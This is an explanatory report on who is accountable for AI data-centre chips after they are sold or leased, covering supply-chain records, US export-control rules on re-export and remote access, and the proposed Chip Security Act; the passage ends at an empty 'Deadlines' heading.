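# Who Answers for AI Chips After They Are Sold or Leased

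## How an AI chip changes hands and what each party knows

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial-intelligence models in data centres. Well-known examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200 and Google's TPU. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and most reach their buyers inside servers that hold several. Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count misleads. Analysts who want a total convert chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. *AI chips*, a running collection of hardware data from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Broadcom, which produces the TPU with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful.

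Chipmakers know how many chips they ship, but no general rule requires anyone to keep a current record of where a chip is or who holds it after it reaches a customer. People can lose track of a chip in any country, through theft, resale, careless inventory or disposal. Most of the cases investigators have examined concern China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips there since October 2022.

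The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs those restrictions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR also apply after the first sale, to re-export (sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfer (passing it to a new holder or putting it to a new use within the same foreign country). A Malaysian company that sells a controlled server to another Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence. Diversion is the movement of hardware to a place, holder or use other than the one the parties declared or the government authorised.

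### The route to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. A foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, makes the processors on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins each processor to fast memory. The finished module has its own serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes from there to the end customer. Some customers buy directly from the designer. Others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mounts the modules in a machine with a separate serial number. Others buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from a distributor. There are few large distributors (the main ones are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and they seldom deal directly with end customers. Resellers are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world.

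How much the chipmaker learns about the buyer depends on the sales route. In a direct sale, it has the customer's name and a delivery address. If the chip goes to a server builder, then a distributor, then a reseller, three companies stand between the chipmaker and the data centre, and each deals mainly with the companies directly before and after it in the chain. A contract may require the reseller to report the final buyer back up the chain, but the chipmaker then relies on the reseller to report accurately.

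The hardware can also change hands again after delivery. The customer may run the server for a few years and then sell it, return a faulty part for replacement, or pay a recycler to take it away. Records become less complete as the hardware gets older.

### What the parties write down

| Handover | Usual records | Who keeps them | Who else can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging plant to chip designer | Batch numbers, test results, serial numbers | The companies involved | Normally nobody |
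| Designer to server builder, distributor or reseller | Purchase order, invoice, serial numbers | Each buyer and seller, for their own deal | Others only by contract or official demand |
| Export to a foreign buyer | Licence papers if the sale needs one, export filing, invoice, end-use statement, bill of lading or air waybill | Exporter, freight forwarder, carrier | BIS and two other US agencies, for the export filing |
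| Arrival at the data centre | Receiving report, inventory log, warranty registration | The customer; the manufacturer for the warranty | The manufacturer, for whatever the customer registers |
| Resale | Contract and invoice | Old and new holder | Normally nobody, unless the goods cross a border |
| Return for repair | Return form, serial numbers of the old and new parts | Manufacturer or repairer, and the customer | Normally nobody |
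| Scrap | Recycler's certificate, if the customer asks for one | Customer and recycler | Normally nobody |

The export filing is the most useful of these to a government. The exporter or its freight forwarder submits the shipment details electronically before the goods leave and gets a transaction number as proof. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all open the filing, but that the government keeps it from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. A chipmaker therefore cannot look up where a reseller sent its chips. The filing also covers only goods leaving the United States. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer goes through other countries' customs, and a server transferred between two companies in the same city does not go through customs at all.

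After delivery, the manufacturer learns about a particular chip mainly when someone requests service for it. Warranty claims and repair returns link a serial number to a company on a given date. This is evidence of custody, but only for customers who request service, and anyone who has diverted a server has a reason not to. Repairs can also unintentionally make the records inaccurate. If the manufacturer replaces a faulty module, the server no longer matches the serial numbers on the original invoice, and someone has to update the list.

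The industry does work on tracing chips, mostly to check who made a device and whether anyone tampered with it on the way to the buyer. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), presented at a January 2026 event of the US standards agency NIST, sets out the position of large cloud and computer companies, including that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic. A trustworthy identity for each chip would help a person searching for a missing one, but it would not by itself require the holder to tell anybody when the chip moves to someone else.

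The records in the table could be combined into a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held an item from its making to its destruction, but nobody routinely does this. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors, exporters or BIS do so for a random sample of chips by matching licences and invoices against carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts, much as certification schemes trace sustainable commodities. They consider it infeasible to follow every chip, because the records are spread across many jurisdictions and some are held by foreign companies. Smugglers can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and see its practical use as confirming that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

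### Title, possession and control

Even a perfect set of invoices would not settle who has a chip, because several companies can truthfully say they have the same one. One company may own it (title), another may have physical custody of it (possession), and a third may have the power to decide what runs on it (control).

A finance company might buy a server and lease it to a cloud firm. The cloud firm has no building of its own, so it places the server with a colocation provider, which supplies space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. The cloud firm then rents the computing capacity to a software developer, who logs in from another country. The finance company holds title to the server but may never see it. The colocation provider has physical possession. The cloud firm and the developer share control, since the cloud firm can cut off the service and the developer chooses the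 workload.

Their knowledge is divided in the same way. The finance company has the strongest legal claim to the server, but it holds only a serial number and a payment schedule. It has little reason to check on the machine while the payments arrive, so it could well be the last to notice if the server disappeared. The colocation provider can measure how much electricity a rack draws but may not know who is using it. The cloud firm knows its customer's name. The developer knows what the server is computing, but possibly not which building it is in.

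A reported case in Malaysia has much the same structure, with three different companies as landlord, operator and user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed, has said that it takes its US export control obligations "extremely seriously", and Malaysian agencies were still checking the facts in late November 2026.

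Malaysia's trade minister acknowledged that the ministry did not yet have details from data centre operators about their China-based customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information, most were bound by confidentiality agreements, and colocation operators in particular might know little about the ultimate users.

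US law has only recently begun to address the difference between possessing a chip and controlling it. BIS used to advise that a company offering computing capacity fell outside the EAR because it shipped nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes that advice and contrasts it with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale notes that BIS appears to be asserting wider authority than before, so the rule's legal basis may be disputed.

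Under the rule, the licence duty also arises if a data centre starts serving such customers after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the duty applies "regardless of whether the person possessing the item was party to the original transaction". The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places it on the data centre's owner, its operator "or other party making the transfer", without ranking them. For the leased server, the duty could fall on the colocation provider or the cloud firm, and the two would have to work out which of them applies for the licence.

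Under the rule, an exporter that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient at the handover that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's approval, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns them. An exporter with these records knows more about the buyer on the day of sale, but no more about what has happened to the chip a year later.

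### Shipments and holdings

A seller's ledger is a list of departures. It grows with every sale, and apart from returns nothing that happens to the hardware afterwards takes an entry off it. What a customer holds today is a different quantity:

holdings = chips received − chips passed on − chips returned − chips scrapped − chips lost or stolen

The seller knows how many units it shipped and usually how many were returned. Only the customer can know how many it resold, scrapped or lost, and it may not discover the losses until it takes inventory. Suppose a server builder ships 1,000 servers to a cloud firm over three years. The firm sells 300, returns 50, scraps 20 and cannot find 5, which leaves it with 625. The builder's records show 1,000 servers shipped, or 950 after returns, and don't include the names of the buyers of the 300 resold servers.

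BIS is in much the same position as the builder. Licence applications and export filings give it quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record cumulative shipments, not what is on site now, and that the EAR's record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. This gap matters most during an inspection, because an official can count the servers and read the serial numbers but still needs a list of what should be there. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips in which a smuggler installed the hardware in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped it to China. CNAS concluded that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export.

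One group of foreign data centres, the Data Center Validated End Users that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips, did have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists that authorisation among the provisions that the November 2026 rule revokes. The same rule creates a new monthly report for chips going to American-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter, which no longer holds the chips, must file it.

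Sales figures by country have the same weakness on a larger scale. In 2025, The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* attributed nearly 18 per cent of Nvidia's sales to Singapore, which it describes as a city with few end users. Many of those chips were presumably used elsewhere. Customs data track the physical goods more closely. Epoch AI combines them with domestic production figures to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But customs records count declared arrivals, so if a chip later leaves a country undeclared, that country's total still includes it unless the analyst corrects for the loss in some other way.

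Malaysia plans a law that would require data centres to state how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The minister behind the plan also said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A tally of imports alone would still count those chips as being in Malaysia.

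### Who should answer for the chip after delivery?

People disagree about who should close the gap between shipments and holdings, and who should bear the consequences when a chip goes missing. One view is that sellers are responsible only for what they knew or had reason to know when they sold, and that each later holder is responsible for its own conduct. A second is that suppliers should keep tracking the chips they have sold, because suppliers are few and know the hardware best. A third is that every holder should report each chip and each transfer to a central registry. A fourth is that suppliers should keep title to the chips and rent them out instead of selling them.

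## The view that sellers answer only for what they know

US export law broadly follows the first of these views. A seller must look into its customer before handing over the chips. Responsibility then passes to the customer, and later to whoever gets the chips next.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the buyer can keep track of the chips more easily than the seller can. Suppose a server builder in California sells 50 servers to a cloud firm in Jakarta. The builder has no key to the data centre and, unless the contract provides for it, no right to enter. It cannot see who signs for deliveries or what leaves the building. The cloud firm can see all of this and can count its servers whenever it likes. Economists who study liability usually want the duty to prevent a loss to fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, and here that party is plainly the cloud firm.

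If the law held the builder liable anyway, it would pay for thefts and frauds that strangers commit years later. The builder would probably charge more to cover the risk, or turn away small and unfamiliar buyers, most of whom are honest.

However, the argument works only if the seller makes a real check at the handover and the law can be enforced against later holders.

### What counts as knowledge

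The EAR define knowledge broadly. A seller knows a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a high probability that the fact is or will become true. BIS may infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded what it had seen or deliberately avoided finding out. The same definition covers "reason to know."

To help sellers apply this, BIS publishes a list of red flags, which are circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. The oldest include a buyer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, an offer to pay cash for something normally financed, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS added eight more in December 2024, alongside new controls on chipmaking and high-bandwidth memory.

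A seller that sees a red flag has to investigate before it ships. Otherwise, under BIS's guidance, it has no duty to verify what its customer tells it unless another provision of the EAR specifically requires it to.

Under the heading "Do not self-blind", the guidance forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding red flags to escape liability. A company may not cut off information that would reach it in normal business, for example by telling its salespeople to stop customers from mentioning where the goods are going. Such a policy is no defence, and BIS will usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

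But the ban on self-blinding covers only information that already reaches the seller, and does not require the seller to look for more. A builder that sold a server to a buyer in Jakarta cannot ignore a warranty claim for it from Shenzhen, but if no claim arrives, nothing in the guidance requires the builder to check with the buyer. A seller that voluntarily set up a tracking system would receive more red flags, and so run more legal risk, than a competitor that did not. This disincentive is probably the worst feature of the knowledge standard as a way of keeping track of chips.

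Sellers also have to check who owns the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes BIS guidance of May 2026 on companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo ("restricted companies"). An exporter needs a licence to supply them with advanced chips, even at an address in Singapore or Malaysia.

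Some breaches do not depend on knowledge. Where the EAR require a licence for a destination, an exporter that ships without one commits a civil violation even if it made an honest mistake. Knowledge does matter for the controls on end uses and end users, and a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful.

### The law follows the goods

BIS claims authority over a controlled item wherever it is, including after every re-export and in-country transfer. Its authority can cover chips that never pass through the United States, because its foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

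According to The National Law Review, a foreign-made advanced chip that is subject to the EAR also stays subject to them when it is built into a foreign-made board or server. Under the de minimis rule, many other foreign-made products fall outside the EAR if they contain only a small share of controlled American content. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a reseller that knows of the restricted use cannot rely on that exemption to avoid the new data-centre controls.

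A reseller in Kuala Lumpur can therefore break American law by selling a server to a Chinese company, even if it has no American staff and bought the server from a Taiwanese firm. So under the first view, each successive holder is responsible on paper, not just the first seller.

Enforcement is weaker than the written rules. BIS cannot easily collect a fine from a small company in another country, but it can put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that sellers may not supply without a licence. That is a serious threat to a data-centre operator that wants to buy next year's chips, but much less so to a shell company set up to buy a single consignment. BIS also has to find out about the transfer first, and it has few inspectors abroad.

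### Licences and reports under the November 2026 rule

The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 still divides responsibility between seller and holder but adds duties for both.

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. WilmerHale notes that the requirement depends on the destination and applies regardless of use, so an unlicensed shipment is now unlawful even if the seller honestly doesn't know the end use. BIS decides applications case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its government's cooperation on enforcement. A&O Shearman reports that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion'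 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where the licence requirement applies whoever the end user is.

The rule helps establish a chain of custody because it covers transfers "within those countries". Before the rule, one Malaysian company could often sell a server to another without telling BIS. Now the seller generally has to apply for a licence and name the new holder. If people comply, BIS will have a new record of lawful resales in these five countries, though it will still have no record of thefts or of sales by resellers that ignore the rule.

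The United Arab Emirates has easier terms. Most transfers there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. No licence is needed if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on a list of companies that BIS has already approved, though those companies must still obey the separate controls on end use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the licence among the rule's new requirements, whereas Legal 500 describes the terms as a continuation of the favourable treatment that BIS gave the country in July 2026.

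The five-country requirement has one large exemption. A seller needs no licence if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In exchange, the exporter files the new monthly report, due by the first business day of the month after each transaction. The National Law Review lists what goes into it:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
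- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping unit
- the TPP (total processing performance, the EAR's measure of a chip's speed)
- the quantity and the transaction date

This is a good record of a shipment, but the list does not include serial numbers. BIS could learn that an exporter sent 400 units of a certain product to an American company's site in Johor in March, but not which 400. If one of them turned up in Shenzhen a year later, an investigator would have to check the exporter's or manufacturer's own files to match it. The reports also would not show a theft from the Johor site, because a theft is not a transaction.

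### When a data centre will not name its customers

A new section 744.24 of the EAR sets a worldwide control on data centres that serve restricted companies. It still uses the knowledge standard, which depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction.

The way an exporter can come to "know" of the restricted use has changed. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough of the know-your-customer information that the exporter must now collect, the exporter has a red flag. If the exporter ships without resolving it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, suppliers cannot treat a lack of customer information as evidence that they need no licence.

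This reverses the usual position, in which a seller that saw no red flags could take the customer's word. It also partly addresses wilful ignorance, since an exporter that asks no questions is now worse off than one that asks. Honest operators, including the Malaysian data centres bound by confidentiality agreements, may still have trouble because their suppliers will be under the same presumption as those of an operator with something to hide.

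The questions also cover the customer's customers. Under the rule's preamble, a data centre can be providing computing power "for" a restricted company when its direct customer is, say, a Singaporean firm that trains AI models ("Super Intelligence" models, in the rule's terms) for a Chinese one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they would need. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the operator audit the customer and suspend or end the service.

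All of this happens before the handover. The exporter has to know more on the day of the sale, but section 744.24 does not require it to ask again later.

### When the customer changes after delivery

The holder is responsible for dealing with later changes, even if it had no part in the original shipment. BIS imposes this duty by counting a change of end use as an in-country transfer. If a data centre in Jakarta stops serving an Indonesian bank and starts serving a Chinese technology group above the threshold, the change needs a licence, even though the servers stay in the same racks and the same company operates them.

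This is a fairly pure form of the first view. The duty to monitor the Jakarta data centre's customer list falls on the people who sign up the customers, not on the American seller.

Exporters must warn recipients because a holder can only comply with a duty it knows about. According to Katten, the warning must be in writing and must also mention BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer. A recipient with that letter on file will find it hard to plead ignorance. Anyone who re-exports or transfers the hardware without a licence must give the same notice, so in principle each new recipient is warned. In practice, the notices will stop at the first holder that neglects to send one. A colocation provider that takes in a tenant's servers may never see a notice.

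Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule applies this deadline to a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define the phrase. Legal 500 notes that it is also unclear what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days run out. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which will worry operators that plan to buy more chips but perhaps not others.

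WilmerHale points out a reason to doubt the rule's legal basis, which is that BIS had itself argued for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. The version in *Remote Access Security Act* (Lawler, 2026), offered as an amendment in the House of Representatives, defines remote access to include access on a "reckless, or negligent basis". This would go further than the present standard, because carelessness could be enough without any awareness of a high probability.

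### How much computing power triggers the rule

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

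That is 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750. Faster chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. A B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), an exception for small orders in that rule would have let a single consignee receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. But that figure limited how many chips a buyer could receive, while the new threshold limits how much computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies. A site with 10,000 H100s can therefore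 stay below the threshold by renting those companies no more than about 750.

Operators must add up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and workloads as one. Splitting a large Chinese customer between two connected buildings therefore does not lower the count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not make clear whether operators must also combine separate restricted customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 500 H100s at the same site. Each would use 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but together they would use 15.8 million, which is over it.

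Smaller arrangements can still need a licence under an older provision, section 744.23, which restricts exports "for" a restricted company. BIS now says this always included cases where such a company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 400 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese firm provides only 4.7 million TPP, but the firm uses 75 per cent of the site. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's advice that companies that violated this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

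That advice is hard to reconcile with the view that sellers answer only for what they knew at the time. A builder that supplied such a site in 2024, knowing who would rent it, may have relied on BIS's guidance that cloud services were outside the EAR. But BIS holds that the sale needed a licence all along.

The new data-centre control has one exemption, for computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. The supplier has to send BIS details to use the exemption.

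To stay within the threshold, an operator needs a reliable running total of the computing power each customer can use. This is a record of capacity sold, so an operator could keep it perfectly and still not notice that a server was missing from the storeroom.

### What the holder does not have to record

The EAR's general recordkeeping rules, in Part 762, require the parties to a transaction to keep the papers it produces, such as contracts, invoices, correspondence and financial records, for five years. The period starts again from any later re-export or diversion that the party knows about. A company that buys servers must keep the purchase documents, but it does not have to list where the servers are now. Avellar and Grunewald observed that even if the company keeps an inventory log, these rules do not cover it.

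For a short time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a programme that went further. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User scheme, which let a foreign data centre that passed a security review receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the data centre had to keep inventory logs, submit reports twice a year and accept limits on moving the hardware. Its peers did not have to provide the logs or reports. An approved operator could transfer chips within a country only to another of its own authorised locations, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export*.

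In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the scheme in two, partly because title, possession and control of chips may lie with different companies. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a "universal" authorisation for sites around the world. They had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorisation, and keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

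The November 2026 rule removed all of this, although an older, general validated end-user programme survives, according to The National Law Review.

The practical loss is easy to exaggerate. The scheme was voluntary, and a company that planned to divert servers was unlikely to volunteer for a security review, so the logs would have covered the operators least likely to be hiding anything. They would still have helped with ordinary carelessness, and they show that BIS thought it reasonable to expect a large data centre to know what hardware it had. The replacement rule deals much more with who uses the chips than with where they are.

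### The terms for licensed sales to China

Sellers make a broader promise when they sell to China with permission. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the bureau reviews licences to export Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones to China and Macau. The bureau used to presume it would refuse them, but now considers them case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets a set of conditions.

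Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* advises applicants to book an independent American laboratory to test the chip's performance, and to document that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. It also advises them to list remote users in the jurisdictions that BIS names.

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, "even remotely or after the sale". The Chinese consignee must screen its own customers, including those that only rent computing power.

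An exporter selling to a data centre in Poland has to check the data centre's customers and send a written notice, but it does not have to vouch for what happens after the sale. An exporter selling to China does have to vouch for that, though it can see no more of what happens inside the data centre. It will have to rely on the consignee's screening and on whatever audit rights it can negotiate. If its promise turns out to be false, BIS at least has the name of the company that made it.

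The strictest terms therefore apply to chips that go to China openly. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the smuggler used a data centre outside China to satisfy the inspectors. The January conditions would not have applied to a sale there.

### When a seller learns of a loss

Suppose the builder in the earlier example sold the 50 servers to the Jakarta cloud firm in 2025, after a proper check and without a licence, because exports to Indonesia did not need one. In 2027 the firm's operations manager mentions on a call that six of the servers are missing. What must the builder do?

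The builder does not have to search for the chips its customer lost. The EAR also impose no general duty to report a customer's loss to BIS. A company that thinks it may have broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure and hope for a lower penalty, but this builder did nothing wrong.

The builder still has several other duties. The EAR forbid anyone to sell, service, finance or forward an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If one of the six servers comes in for repair from an address in China, the builder must refuse the job unless BIS authorises it. The loss is also a red flag for the next order from Jakarta, so the builder will need a convincing explanation before it ships anything more. If it learns that the servers were diverted, it must keep its records of the sale for another five years.

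The builder would have stricter duties under a licence. A company's statements to BIS to obtain a licence remain in effect, and the company must notify BIS promptly in writing if it learns that a material fact has changed. If the builder had named the Jakarta site as the place of use, it would be hard to argue that six missing servers were immaterial. BIS can also add reporting conditions to the licence. For a sale made without a licence, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the builder's export filing was true when the goods arrived and that a later theft did not make it false.

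So two builders with the same information about the same kind of loss can have different duties, depending on whether the original sale needed a licence. This difference is hard to defend even on the first view. That view excuses a seller from policing goods it no longer owns, but passing on a report it has already received is not policing. Congress could require sellers to report any loss they learn of, as the proposed Chip Security Act would for some chips, without changing the other rules. The most likely objection is that customers would stop telling suppliers about losses if they knew the suppliers had to tell BIS.

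Even with that duty, the builder could report only what it heard. A manager who had sold the six servers himself would have no reason to mention them, and without another source the builder would have nothing to tell BIS.

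## The view that suppliers should keep tracking what they have sold

In that example, the builder relied on its customer for information about the six missing servers. People who favour a continuing duty want the supplier to have its own source of information, so that someone outside the customer's company can still check on the chips years after the sale.

The main attempt to write this into law is the Chip Security Act, a bill that Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025 with Democrat Bill Foster and six other members.

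### Why the supplier?

The customer can count its servers most easily, but it may be the smuggler. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the people holding the 2,400 chips presumably knew exactly where the chips were and did not want to disclose it. A useful monitor must be able to find the chips and be unlikely to have helped move them. Supporters of the bill think the chip designer fits this description better than anyone else in the supply chain.

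The designer has the technical means to track its chips because it writes their firmware and much of the software they need. It could add a function that exchanges timed signals with a server at a known place, and the delay would show the chip's maximum distance from that server. Foster has said that Nvidia's representatives told him they could do this. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is a sponsor's memory of a private conversation, so it deserves little weight by itself.

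Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia would now require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use the software so that the US government could audit where the processors are.

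Another argument for this view is that a few companies design nearly all the advanced chips, and they have American offices and assets that BIS can reach. One change to Nvidia's software could cover machines that passed through hundreds of resellers. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group affiliated with the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling unless technology enables companies to report it and the law requires them to.

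Suppliers also have commercial leverage. A neocloud that refuses to install Fleet Intelligence may not get next year's chips. Like the Entity List, this threat works badly against a shell company that intends to buy only once.

Suppliers are less independent than they may seem, because they would have to police their best customers. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer while it faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Megaspeed says that it complies with export law. Whether or not the allegations are true, a company that earns billions from a buyer has a reason not to investigate that buyer too closely. This is a reason to give BIS access to the results of the supplier's checks, and perhaps to have someone else run them.

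The knowledge standard discourages suppliers from tracking chips voluntarily, and a legal duty to track them would at least remove that disincentive. If every American designer had to track its chips, doing so would put none of them at a disadvantage, except against foreign rivals.

### How the bill reached the defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the United States is going to export such chips,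 "we need confidence" that the Chinese military will not get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach it to. By mid-July, the Senate planned to include it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to a news report reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office. It was in that version by November, when a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive strengthened support for chip controls in both parties. The White House had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

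On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Eastland's sources told her that the bill had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law, but as of 4 December Congress had neither published the final package nor voted on it.

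### Which chips the bill covers

The later wording is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The final package may differ in some details.

The amendment covers advanced chips, and the computers that contain them, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It identifies them by their export-control classification numbers (chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers) and also covers anything functionally equivalent. It does not cover ordinary central processors or chips that mainly route network traffic.

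Its requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, but not to chips inside the United States. A server that reached Jakarta in 2025 would therefore seem to need a security mechanism only if its owner later re-exported or transferred it. That leaves out most of the hardware already abroad, including any that has gone missing.

The amendment requires that each chip "be secured" but leaves the Commerce Department to clarify, after public comment, who must comply. The department may set different requirements for different regions and parties. The amendment exempts companies that only manufacture chips, so the duty would not fall on a foundry such as TSMC.

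### Location checks, audits and sworn statements

Each covered chip must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether it has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo and any others that the Secretary of Commerce names. The amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
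- regular attestations that every chip is accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that the Secretary considers reliable
- location pings through a trusted server
- anything else that can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern

To rely on attestations, an American company has to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a site in Johor could probably meet this test, but a finance company that leases servers to strangers could not.

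The audits and attestations largely come from the holder's side. Someone counts the machines on the customer's premises, or the company that runs them signs a statement. If Commerce relied on these two methods, the supplier would have little more to do after the sale than it does now. The bill's June wording is closer to a general instruction to Commerce to find some way of checking than to the tracking law for chipmakers that its supporters usually describe, and it leaves open who would be responsible.

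### Deadlines

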